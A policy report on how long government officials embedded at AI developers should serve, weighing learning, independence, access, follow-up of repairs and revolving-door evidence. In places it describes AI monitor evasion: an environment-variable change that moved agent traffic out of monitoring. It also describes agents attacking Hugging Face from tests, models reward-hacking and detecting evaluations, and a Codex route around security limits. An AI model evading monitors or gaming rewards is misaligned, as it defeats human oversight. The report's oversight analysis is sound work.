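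A short list of compulsory questions would still be useful, given how much Florida's reminders helped. Officials could be required to ask at every major release which tests the developer had dropped, how many times it had run each test, and how long staff had taken to look at alerts. This would help prevent officials from getting out of the habit of asking. It would do little to reveal faults that nobody had thought of, like those METR's researcher found at Anthropic.

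The recall study suggests another arrangement that doesn't require shorter postings. The FDA's investigators seem to have done well when they returned to a firm after somebody else's inspection. Similarly, after an official led the review of one major release at a developer, a colleague posted at another developer would lead the next. The resident official would explain the systems to the colleague, then lead the review after that.

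## How long does an official need to understand a developer?

Nobody appears to have measured how long an official needs to understand an AI developer. The closest figures come from training programmes in other fields. Nuclear inspectors in the United States have two years to qualify, and examiners at the FDIC take about three. Both groups spend much of that time learning the trade, so an official who already knew how frontier models work could probably learn how one company works faster, perhaps in six months to a year, though some of the early lessons would be out of date by then.

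### Systems, decisions and people

The official has to learn how the developer's technical systems work, how it really makes decisions, and whom to ask about either.

Skill helps most in understanding the technical systems, but it isn't enough. The METR researcher at Anthropic in March found that some of the company's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding agent. Charnock and colleagues explain that changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on) gave an agent's traffic a different label and made it much less likely to be monitored. This was the flaw that METR called "highly non-obvious". A security expert could have read all of the monitor's code and found nothing wrong, because the weakness was in how another piece of software decided which traffic to send it.

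Decisions are harder to study because an official has to wait for them to come up. If a developer made a major release every four months, someone on a one-year tour would see three, and might never see how managers behave after a serious incident. Reading the written policy may not make up for this, since it may say that a committee approves each release when the people involved actually settle the matter in a meeting the week before. Wills expects supervisors to build expertise partly by watching internal meetings, and Charnock and colleagues note that meetings can reveal where practice differs from the written process.

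Knowing whom to ask matters because staff often don't write down what they know. One Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the "main way" the company had defended against reward hacks, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. A policy document might list that measure next to ten others without indicating that it was the most important. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison to coordinate a review, which would save an official some frustrating early weeks. An official who still sends every question through the liaison a year later hasn't learned whom to ask.

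### How long inspectors and examiners train

The NRC has separate requirements for learning to inspect and learning about a particular plant. Its *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) requires inspectors to qualify within 24 months. An operations inspector who later moves to another site must also complete training on that site's type of reactor as soon as feasible, and within two years of the move. Most inspectors may finish much sooner, but the NRC accepts that a fully qualified inspector may work at a plant for some time before completing the training for it.

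The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) describes how resident inspectors take on the job in stages. They spend a few weeks learning to enter a plant safely, deal with its staff, respond to an emergency and recognise an allegation of wrongdoing. A basic phase covers the plant's design and the inspection system over several months, depending on the trainee's earlier experience. The trainee's manager then visits the site to judge whether the trainee can work out the plant's condition, spot what needs following up, and talk to staff at all levels.

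The trainee must pass this assessment before becoming an apprentice at a site. Apprentices do the daily work on their own while the senior resident inspector teaches them the more complex parts. They qualify once a panel of current or former inspectors has tested them on simulated cases. The NRC's overview does not give the length of the apprentice phase.

A government could use similar stages at an AI developer. A new official could work through a list of compulsory questions within weeks, but might need a more experienced colleague's help for much longer to judge whether the answers were good enough.

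Bank examiners take longer. According to the OCC's *Entry-Level Bank Examiner*, new recruits spend six to eight months on a training team that takes part in real examinations. After several years of formal training they take a test, and those who pass can lead examinations. At the FDIC, earning the equivalent commission takes about three years and includes passing a technical exam, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2025).

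These figures probably overstate how long an official would need at an AI developer, because the programmes take people who are new to the work, but AISI already employs people who have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Federal Reserve (2017) lets its regional banks request exemptions from parts of the training for experienced recruits, and the NRC gives credit for earlier experience. On the other hand, the exams test whether someone can examine banks in general, so a person may pass without knowing how a particular bank's managers make decisions.

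Better teaching can also shorten the learning time. *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*, from the nuclear industry's lobby group, NEI, reports that Duke Energy cut the training of new reactor operators at its six nuclear stations from 15–24 months to 12. This is the industry's own account, and operators have a different job from inspectors, but it suggests that some of the time people spend learning a complicated plant is due to how the course is organised.

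A government could teach the general part of the job before a posting begins. An official who had spent a year testing models at AISI or its American counterpart would mainly need to learn about the company. The government would have to hire people well before it needed them on site. The 2026 edition of the FDIC Office of Inspector General's report makes the same point about examiners. The agency lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025, and it can't replace an experienced examiner with a new recruit in less than three years.

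### How fast the knowledge ages

Some facts about a model change before the developer has finished training it. Charnock and colleagues cite a study that measured how often the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training. If an official had tested an early version and correctly concluded that o3 rarely noticed tests, that conclusion would soon have been badly out of date.

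OpenAI's internal systems also changed quickly in 2026. The company temporarily slowed its model development after the Hugging Face break-in, but it was expanding its agent monitoring that summer while METR and Redwood Research tested that monitoring. METR published an account of the tests on 22 October, three months after they began, so its readers were learning about a system that had been changing for three months.

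The way developers use AI internally is changing too. Charnock and colleagues report that companies increasingly let their most capable models assist with complex work or lead it. An official who had learned which engineers review an agent's code might find a few months later that another agent reviews most of it. The same engineers might still work there, but they would not be able to tell the official as much.

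Reporting intervals give a rough idea of how long people think information about a developer stays useful. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish at least quarterly. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The Federal Reserve, by comparison, reviews the content of its examiner training at least once a year. The quarterly intervals suggest that an AI developer's internal systems can change a lot in three months, though none of these intervals measures how fast knowledge goes out of date.

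Older knowledge can still be valuable. During its training in 2025, o3 increasingly sought reward for its own sake. OpenAI apparently did not fully fix this in later models, because METR found that one of the main motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was to understand how the test's scorer worked. An official who remembered the problem with o3 would have had good reason to ask whether newer models still had it, even if they knew little about the new software.

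Knowledge of how decisions are made may also last longer than knowledge of software, although a change of management can suddenly make it obsolete. Within about a year, the FDIC replaced about half of its division and office directors and other senior staff reporting to its chairman. That happened during an unusual upheaval, but AI developers also reorganise, and a list of whom to ask is useful only while those people keep the same jobs.

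### A simple model of tour length

A simple model can illustrate how officials' learning and their fading independence together affect the best length of a tour, but it can't estimate that length because nobody knows the right numbers to put into it.

Suppose an official arrives knowing nothing about the developer and completely independent of it. Understanding grows quickly at first and then more slowly, while independence gradually fades. The official's usefulness after t months is one multiplied by the other:

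usefulness = (1 − e^(−t/a)) × e^(−t/b)

Here e is the constant 2.718 (rounded), a is the learning time, and b is the time over which independence fades, with a and b in months. If a is 6, the official understands 63 percent of what there is to learn after six months and 86 percent after a year. If b is 60, the official keeps 82 percent of their independence after a year and 37 percent after five years. A score of 1 would mean complete understanding and complete independence. Because the formula multiplies the two, an official who understands everything but has no independence left scores zero.

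With these numbers, the official is most useful after about 14 months, when the score reaches 0.72. But replacing them then would be a mistake, because the successor would start again at zero. A government that always wants someone in the post should choose the tour with the highest average usefulness. For a tour of T months, the average is:

(1/T) × [b(1 − e^(−T/b)) − c(1 − e^(−T/c))], where c = ab/(a + b)

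The table gives this average for several tours, with b fixed at 60. The last column also accounts for the official's knowledge going out of date.

| Length of tour | Learning time of 6 months | Learning time of 12 months | Learning time of 6 months, with ageing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 12 months | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 24 months | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 30 months | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
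| 42 months | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 60 months | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 84 months | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

If learning takes six months, the best tour is about 30 months. After that, the official's usefulness falls below the average for the tour so far, so each further month would lower that average. If learning takes 12 months, the best tour is about 42 months.

The exact length of a tour matters little within a wide range. With a six-month learning time, any tour between 18 months and four years gives at least 94 percent of the best possible average. A four-month tour, the length of Apollo's planned stay at OpenAI, gives less than half of the best average, while a seven-year tour gives more than three-quarters. If these numbers are roughly right, a government unsure about the length should worry more about moving people too early than about keeping them a year too long.

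Doubling either the learning time or the time over which independence fades lengthens the best tour by only about 40 percent. So a government could be quite wrong about one of these numbers and still choose a reasonable tour length. But if independence faded over 24 months instead of 60, the best tour would shorten to about 18 months.

### Why fast change can shorten the best tour

The model suggests that rapid change at a company is not a reason for officials to stay longer, even though it gives them more to learn.

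Suppose the official still learns at a rate of one-sixth of what they don't know per month, but what they do know now goes out of date at a rate of one-twelfth per month. This is what a time constant of 12 months means. Early on, the official knows little and has little to lose. Later they have less left to learn and more that can go out of date. Once they understand two-thirds of the company, they gain one-eighteenth a month and lose one-eighteenth a month, so their understanding stops growing. The formula becomes:

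usefulness = (2/3) × (1 − e^(−t/4)) × e^(−t/60)

The 4 in the formula is the new time constant. It comes from adding the two monthly rates, one-sixth and one-twelfth, to get one-quarter. The official gets close to their limit sooner because the limit is lower. After a year they have 95 percent of the understanding they will ever have, compared with 86 percent if nothing went out of date. Staying longer adds less understanding, while independence keeps fading at the same speed, so the best tour length falls from about 30 months to about 24.

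The average also falls, from 0.61 to 0.45, which matters much more than the six months taken off the tour. Rapid change makes every official less useful, and no tour length can make up for that. More staff or better records of what the developer has changed might help.

One good objection to this result is that rapid change might make the company harder to learn as well as making old knowledge obsolete. If it doubled the learning time to 12 months, the best tour would go back up to about 30 months, with an average of only 0.30. Another is that the model treats all knowledge as ageing at the same speed. If an official's most valuable knowledge is of past promises and recurring faults, like the reward-seeking in o3, it may last for years, which would favour a longer tour. So whether rapid change favours longer tours depends on the kind of change.

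### The missing numbers

Nobody appears to have measured any of the model's three inputs at an AI developer: how long learning takes, how fast independence fades, and how fast knowledge ages. The training programmes suggest only that learning times of 6 and 12 months are plausible. The rate at which independence fades is the hardest to estimate, since studies of inspectors found effects by a second or third visit but American audit partners showed no decline within five years. American Banker reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have five-year rotation policies for officials comparable to the FDIC's case managers. The model's 60 months match that interval, but a rotation policy doesn't show how fast independence fades.

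The model also leaves out any advantage a newcomer has from seeing the company afresh. METR's researcher at Anthropic would score about 0.11 at the end of the three-week stay, yet found several faults that the company didn't know about. Perhaps a specialist with a narrow task learns much faster than someone who has to understand a whole company. Or perhaps a little understanding is enough to find a serious fault, at least while nobody else from outside has looked. Either explanation would make short visits more useful than the first row of the table suggests.

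A government could measure fairly cheaply how quickly its officials inside a developer learn and how quickly their knowledge goes out of date. Every three months, it could ask each official to trace a recent alert from the monitor to the person who dealt with it, explain who approved the latest model for internal use, and name the people who could confirm both answers. Colleagues could check the answers against the developer's records. Asking former officials the same questions six and twelve months after they left would show how much of their knowledge was still correct. The results would be rough with only a few officials, but better than a figure borrowed from nuclear plants or banks.

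## How does length of posting affect what an official is shown and can change?

A longer posting probably gets an official more information from a developer's staff, and it leaves time to follow a fault through to a tested repair. It does much less to widen the official's formal access, because a contract or law sets that. An official in their second year may know the company well but still not be allowed to read its internal messages.

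### What the agreement grants and what staff volunteer

Formal access covers the systems, documents and meetings that an official is entitled to see or attend. It changes when somebody signs new terms. Informal access is what people choose to tell the official, such as a warning over lunch that a report leaves out the worst test result. It builds up slowly as people get to know the official, but can disappear in a day.

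An official with only formal access can read an accurate figure and get the wrong impression. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported gaps in its monitoring of less than 0.1 percent of traffic. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. An official who saw only the figure would have had little reason to ask about those tests, though an engineer who worked on them could have explained the gap quickly.

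Formal access can also widen as a relationship continues. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with both governments' testers (CAISI is now CAISSI). According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, AISI's testers met the company weekly and sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI gave them internal policy material, prototypes, and versions of its models with some protections removed. This is the company's own account of remote testing, and it doesn't show that OpenAI gave this access because the relationship had lasted. But weekly contact must have made it easier for AISI to ask for what it needed next.

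Informal access depends more on being on site. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell on-site reviewers things in conversation that they would not put through a documented channel, including worries they have not raised with their managers. Developers have reason to see this as a security risk. Some of the precautions that Charnock and colleagues suggest, such as escorts and separate workspaces, would also prevent many of these conversations. Reuters reported that OpenAI had METR's and Redwood's researchers accompanied on site during the summer pilot. An escort is a nuisance on a three-week visit, but an official who is still escorted after two years might never have a candid conversation with staff.

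### Expecting to meet again

One argument that longer tenure improves access comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two people who will deal with each other only once may each do best by not cooperating. If they expect to meet many times, each has a reason to cooperate now, because the other can return the favour or retaliate later. For example, a developer's team might report a fault early, and the official might respond by giving the team time to fix it before writing a formal finding.

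The argument implies that an official who is about to leave has less to offer a team and less to threaten it with. Suppose that telling the official about a fault creates three days of extra work for the team, and that good relations with the official save it one day a month because it can answer questions by phone instead of in writing. If the official has a year left, those three days of work protect a saving of twelve days. With two months left, the saving is only two days, so a purely self-interested team would keep quiet. The team would stop volunteering faults about three months before the official left, which is a quarter of a one-year posting but only a twelfth of a three-year one.

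This changes if the team expects the next official to read the file. If that official will be more patient with teams that have been open, the team has a reason to report a fault even in the predecessor's last week, because the developer expects to deal with the government again, whoever holds the post. The argument therefore supports a continuous government presence more strongly than it supports long tenure for one person.

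Departing officials may also be stricter, because they no longer need to protect their relationship with the developer. Chinese audit partners were still effective in their last year with a company. They required more corrections that year, perhaps because a successor would soon read their files.

Repeated dealing can also make an official too cautious, because staff can answer the threat of stricter oversight by threatening to stop talking. The New York Fed examiner who worried about discouraging Goldman Sachs from disclosing deals was responding to this kind of threat. It works best against officials who have no other way to get the information. Officials who rely on goodwill have more to lose with each year they spend building it, whereas a legal right to documents would let them get through a few months of poor relations.

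Employees may hold back for as long as an official is present. Charnock and colleagues warn that they might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. A longer posting could help, since people get tired of watching their words and may forget the official is there. It could also make the problem worse by giving them more time to get used to the private channels. An official could check the records for signs of this. If a meeting's minutes include a major decision but there is no sign of earlier debate, the debate probably happened elsewhere.

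### Would staff talk to an official at all?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks government experts would get almost no informal access. He predicts that if these experts sat down with a developer's safety team, the team would leave, and that if they joined a Slack channel, it would go quiet. He thinks established evaluators such as METR would do better because safety teams know them and they understand the culture, including which remarks are jokes. This is one reason he wants private evaluators inside developers; another is that he dislikes putting officials into private firms.

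If staff are quiet because the official is a stranger who doesn't understand them, a longer posting should largely fix that, though nobody has tested this prediction. The government could also save some time by posting people who used to work at a developer, as some of AISI's staff did.

Company staff may be quiet around an official because the official works for the government. An engineer might like the official and still not want to be the source of a finding that delays a release. The risk to the company is real, since California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro. A longer posting wouldn't change what the government could do with the information. A clear rule on how officials may use casual remarks would help more, such as a promise to confirm them from records before putting them in a report. Legal protection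 for employees who speak to officials would also help more.

Leicht accepts that evaluators who get on well with a developer are less likely to confront it. He expects this to matter less once a government requires the evaluations, because evaluators would then depend less on the developer's goodwill. By the same reasoning, long tenure is safer when officials have a legal right to what they need, because they can argue with the developer in their second year without losing access. Leicht thinks some risk of social capture would remain even if evaluations were required, and suggests rotating evaluators.

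### What OpenAI lets its assessors see and publish

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements show how much a developer can control when outsiders need its consent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to. According to UA.News, Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad.

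If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. One researcher told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

According to thezvi, Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But it also means that informal access produces little public evidence unless the assessor has time to confirm what people say.

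A longer stay would help officials follow up on what they hear. An official who hears in March that a team skipped some tests could look for the missing results in April and see whether the team skips tests again at the next release. An official posted for only six weeks might have to leave without finding out whether the claim was true.

OpenAI's terms for publishing have varied between engagements, even with the same evaluators. METR's statement on redactions in the Hugging Face investigation appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

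| Assessment at OpenAI | What the evaluators may publish | May they tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face investigation | A detailed report, from which OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms | Yes. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions |
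| METR and Redwood, monitoring pilot | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61-page report | Not independently |
| Apollo | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

Transluce may not share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Those may be the models the public knows least about.

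None of these restrictions expires after a certain time at the company. A posted official would mostly report to the government, so public redactions would matter less, but the government and the company would still have to agree on whether the official could pass on what employees said. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and want the developer to give a reason for every refusal. Under that rule, a long posting would produce a useful record of what the company had refused to show and why.

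### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property. OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had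 once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of sensitive information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and its statement did not explain the further breach. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the statement also left unclear whether the three had been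 told.

OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but outsiders can't tell from the public statements. Either way, the dismissals could make employees quieter. An employee who doesn't know which conversation wasn't allowed has a reason to avoid all of them, and the three researchers warned that their former colleagues were already becoming afraid to speak.

The dismissals also show that long tenure does not guarantee informal access, because the employees who trust an official may leave before the official does. METR lost the person who knew most about its questions, and an official who had spent a year getting to know an engineer could lose that contact just as suddenly. Written rules on what staff may tell an official, agreed before the posting starts, would probably protect these conversations better than an extra year of tenure. They would also protect the company, which could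 point to the rule an employee had broken.

### AISI's lost weeks

A good relationship with a developer cannot protect an official's access if another government intervenes. In September 2026, when AISI was almost three years old, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from it. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

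As far as is publicly known, AISI had done nothing to lose the developers' confidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but conclude that it can no longer count on its privileged access.

The 17 days before access returned would be about a seventh of a four-month posting, but only 2 percent of a two-year tour. A longer tour therefore makes an interruption less harmful, unless it falls in the weeks before a major release. A British official at an American developer would need an agreement that covered such an interruption, for instance by letting them later examine the material they missed. The official would also need the American government's support, or at least its promise not to interfere.

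### What length suits the developer

Developers have reasons to prefer either short or long postings. A short posting with a fixed end has a predictable cost. But much of the expense comes at the start, when the company vets officials, issues laptops and sets up permissions, so a company that expects to host officials for years would save money by replacing them less often.

Tour length also affects the risk that a developer's secrets will leak. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, Reuters has reported. An official who stays longer learns more, including the engineers' unwritten methods, but shorter tours expose secrets to more people. Over six years, a single post would expose the company's secrets to six officials if tours lasted one year, and to two if they lasted three. A developer might reasonably prefer the longer tours, even though each official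 would learn more.

The developer gets much of the public credit when it announces the arrangement. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal developers signed in September, and ITPro reported them as a response to political pressure. Critics noticed the agreements' limits within a day, so the announcement may not have helped as much as OpenAI hoped. To keep the credit, a company has to let the assessors publish something outsiders believe, and an assessment with some embarrassing findings is more believable than one with none. A confident developer therefore has a reason to accept a longer stay, while one that expects bad findings has a reason to prefer a short stay or none. Charnock and colleagues warn that if developers decide when assessments take place, they may commission them mainly when they expect good results.

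The developer's power to refuse renewal matters most. A contract renewed every six months gives the developer three chances to end a two-year presence early. The possibility of refusal can be enough to influence an official or institute that wants to stay, because they will know when renewal is due. Some agreements could also include an exit clause that would let the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings.

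A developer may be most comfortable with a short contract that it keeps renewing with the same agreeable official. The government would then have the risks of long tenure, but the official would lack the job security that makes it easier to disagree. The government could avoid this by agreeing a term of several years for the post and choosing who fills it. The developer might still want some say over individuals, as states have with nuclear inspectors. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes to send them, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer could similarly object to a particular official on stated security grounds, but it should not be able to reject someone for asking difficult questions at another company.

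### From a finding to a tested repair

Some repairs are quick enough to be finished within even the shortest posting. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts to do part of its work, and Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. According to TMCnet, American government testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched them within one business day of the testers' reports. The engineers presumably agreed that these were faults, and the repairs did not require them to delay a release or change how they worked.

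A finding takes longer to resolve when someone disputes it or has to pay for the remedy, and the official then needs someone to raise it with. METR's public report on the Anthropic exercise describes no formal procedure for cases where the company refuses to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues propose going first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. An official would already report to the government, but someone there would still have to take up the matter with the company.

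Suppose an official finds that nobody reads the monitor's weekend alerts until Monday. The dates in this example are invented, but none of the steps is unusual.

| Week of the posting | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | The official discovers the delay and tells the monitoring team |
| 14 | The team replies that weekend alerts are rarely serious, so the official goes to the senior safety manager |
| 22 | The manager agrees but has no budget, and the official goes to the oversight committee |
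| 30 | The company starts paying people to work at weekends |
| 34 | The official checks the logs and finds that someone now reads the alerts within an hour |
| 52 | A new model produces three times as many alerts, and the official checks again |

An official on a four-month posting would leave in week 17 or 18, while the safety manager was still considering the problem. The monitoring team might know the departure date. If so, its easiest response would be to promise a review and wait for the official to leave. An official on a one-year posting would see the repair but have to leave just as the new model put it under strain.

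In this example, 24 weeks pass between discovery and the first retest, so no official on a four-month posting could see a problem through to its retest. An official on a one-year posting could do so only for problems found in the first 28 weeks, or about 54 percent of the tour. That share is 77 percent for a two-year tour and 85 percent for a three-year tour, so most of the gain from extending a one-year tour comes from the second year. A successor with good notes could also do the retest, but might find it harder to win an argument about what the company had promised.

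Retesting once may not be enough. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic occasionally updates its monitoring filters without measuring how this affects the share of harmful behaviour they catch. A fix could therefore stop working months later without anyone intending it. METR and Redwood also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents, called Codex, to get around security limits and use all of their users' permissions. When these findings came out in October, METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's patches or checked whether they lasted.

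An official who stays long enough to find that a repair has failed still needs someone with the power to order another. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had many open findings when it collapsed. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer could decline to fix problems even if a long posting had allowed the official to identify them accurately.

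## How do pay, careers and politics affect a posted official?

An official who hopes to work for an AI developer one day may be lenient with it, or may work harder to demonstrate skill. Studies of other regulators have found both patterns. American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them, while government lawyers who left for firms specialising in securities cases had tended to win larger penalties before leaving. An official's own government can also apply pressure. In April 2026 CAISI lost its new director after four days, which a limit on tour length would not have prevented.

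### Lenient or tough?

An official may be lenient without any explicit deal, because they can guess what a future employer would like. But if the firm is short of expertise, the official has a reason to be thorough, since a record of finding serious faults makes them more attractive to hire.

This kind of thoroughness can still harm the public. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) point out that officials may favour complicated rules because they can later sell their knowledge of them. An official at an AI developer could design a reporting procedure that only a specialist can follow, then apply for the job of carrying it out.

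### Lawyers and bank regulators

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study 58 percent were still at the SEC, and 31 percent had left for private law firms.

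Lawyers who moved to firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three of the study's measures: the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the range for such defense work, the cases of those who joined firms at the 75th percentile had brought in 28 percent higher damages, and were 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to include a charge against the chief executive.

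This makes sense if such firms are hiring lawyers for their skill in fighting the SEC. But no lawyer in the study joined a law firm they had faced in a case, whereas a posted official might well want a job at the developer under review. The study also couldn't include cases that the SEC decided not to bring, which would be the equivalent of concerns that a posted official never reports.

Law firms with more former SEC lawyers obtained lower damages for their clients. A friendly relationship may therefore matter more after an official leaves government than before. A former official now working at a developer could call their successor and sincerely argue that an old concern was never serious.

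Lucca and colleagues traced the careers of 34,064 current and former bank regulators using CVs they had posted online. More regulators moved to the private sector when and where enforcement was heavy, the opposite of what would be expected if banks rewarded leniency. This evidence is indirect, because it compares states and years and cannot show how any one regulator treated a future employer. Banks may also hire more former regulators in strict periods because they need help with the rules, even if the people they hire were never strict.

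Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. Investors might have been expecting favours from the regulator or better management. The evidence mostly favours better management, because firm-specific swings in the share price fell in the quarter after the hire, by about 7.5 percent of their average. Shive and Forster also found scant evidence of lower fines or lighter enforcement in the two years before and after. But they could see only public enforcement, and a supervisor can do a bank many favours in private.

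### The patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides the best evidence of leniency towards a particular future employer. It links more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not easily favour a firm by picking its best applications.

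Patent examiners who later moved to private firms granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers. They also granted more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code, which suggests that they were trying to improve their job prospects in a place where they hoped to work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to future employers later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, a common sign of lower quality.

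Patent examiners tended to find later jobs near where they had studied. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that those who eventually left the patent office were more generous to firms near their old university even before any job existed, while examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. They use this to answer the objection that examiners simply admired certain firms, approved their work for that reason, and then went to join them.

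Posted officials would resemble patent examiners more than SEC lawyers. They would deal repeatedly with one firm that might hire them, and their supervisors, like the busy ones who approve most junior examiners' decisions, would struggle to check all their work. But AI developers need people who can find faults. An official who discovers a gap in the monitoring software demonstrates a skill the company wants, and the repair may take only a day. Reporting that company managers ignored a warning, or that a release should wait a month, demonstrates the same skill but makes enemies. An official looking for a job might therefore report software faults readily but go easy on managers. Headquarters could easily miss this because the reports would still contain plenty of findings.

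### What governments can pay

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times. CAISI's top rate for a research scientist is almost the same. NIST (2025) advertised such a post in Washington or San Francisco at $120,579 to $195,200 a year.

Exact figures for developers' pay are harder to find, but The New York Times reports that many AISI staff have given up multimillion-dollar packages. A researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a developer would earn about $1.6 million less over a two-year tour on AISI's top salary.

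Britain has already stretched its pay rules considerably. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* shows that more than half of the £145,000 is a technical allowance, £76,230 on top of a civil service salary of £68,770. A second allowance of the same size would still leave the imaginary researcher more than $700,000 a year short. AISI also offers a good pension. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Research Scientist*, the employer contributes £24,624 on a salary of £85,000. The pension probably appeals more to someone planning a career in government than to someone who expects to leave in two years.

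Some of AISI's staff call their time there a "tour of duty". People who accept a pay cut out of a sense of duty presumably care about the work, and may be less likely than a typical patent examiner to trade a finding for a job offer. But the phrase also implies that they expect to leave.

AISI's contracts are short by the standards of other inspectors. Its Tech Nation advertisement for a cyber security researcher asks recruits to stay for at least 24 months. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised temporary jobs, loans and secondments lasting 12 to 24 months. A recruit on a 24-month contract who spent the first six months testing models in London would have 18 months left for a posting. The simple model of learning and independence suggested a best tour of about 30 months, which is too long for such a contract.

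NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits as well as ordinary federal jobs. A guest researcher or secondee often has an employer to go back to, so they needn't look for a job when the posting ends. But the government should check whether that employer takes money from an AI developer.

Officials may not want long stays even where their contracts allow them. Among the bank regulators that Lucca and colleagues studied, about 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Better-educated regulators tended to leave sooner. The sample came from CVs posted online, and people who post them may be unusually mobile, but the decline suggests that few officials might reach a five-year tour limit.

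### Moves between government and developers

People already move between government and AI developers in both directions. AISI has hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, as a column in Mint notes, Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. The same year Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Officials can see from these moves that such jobs exist, though none of the moves shows that anyone did a developer a favour.

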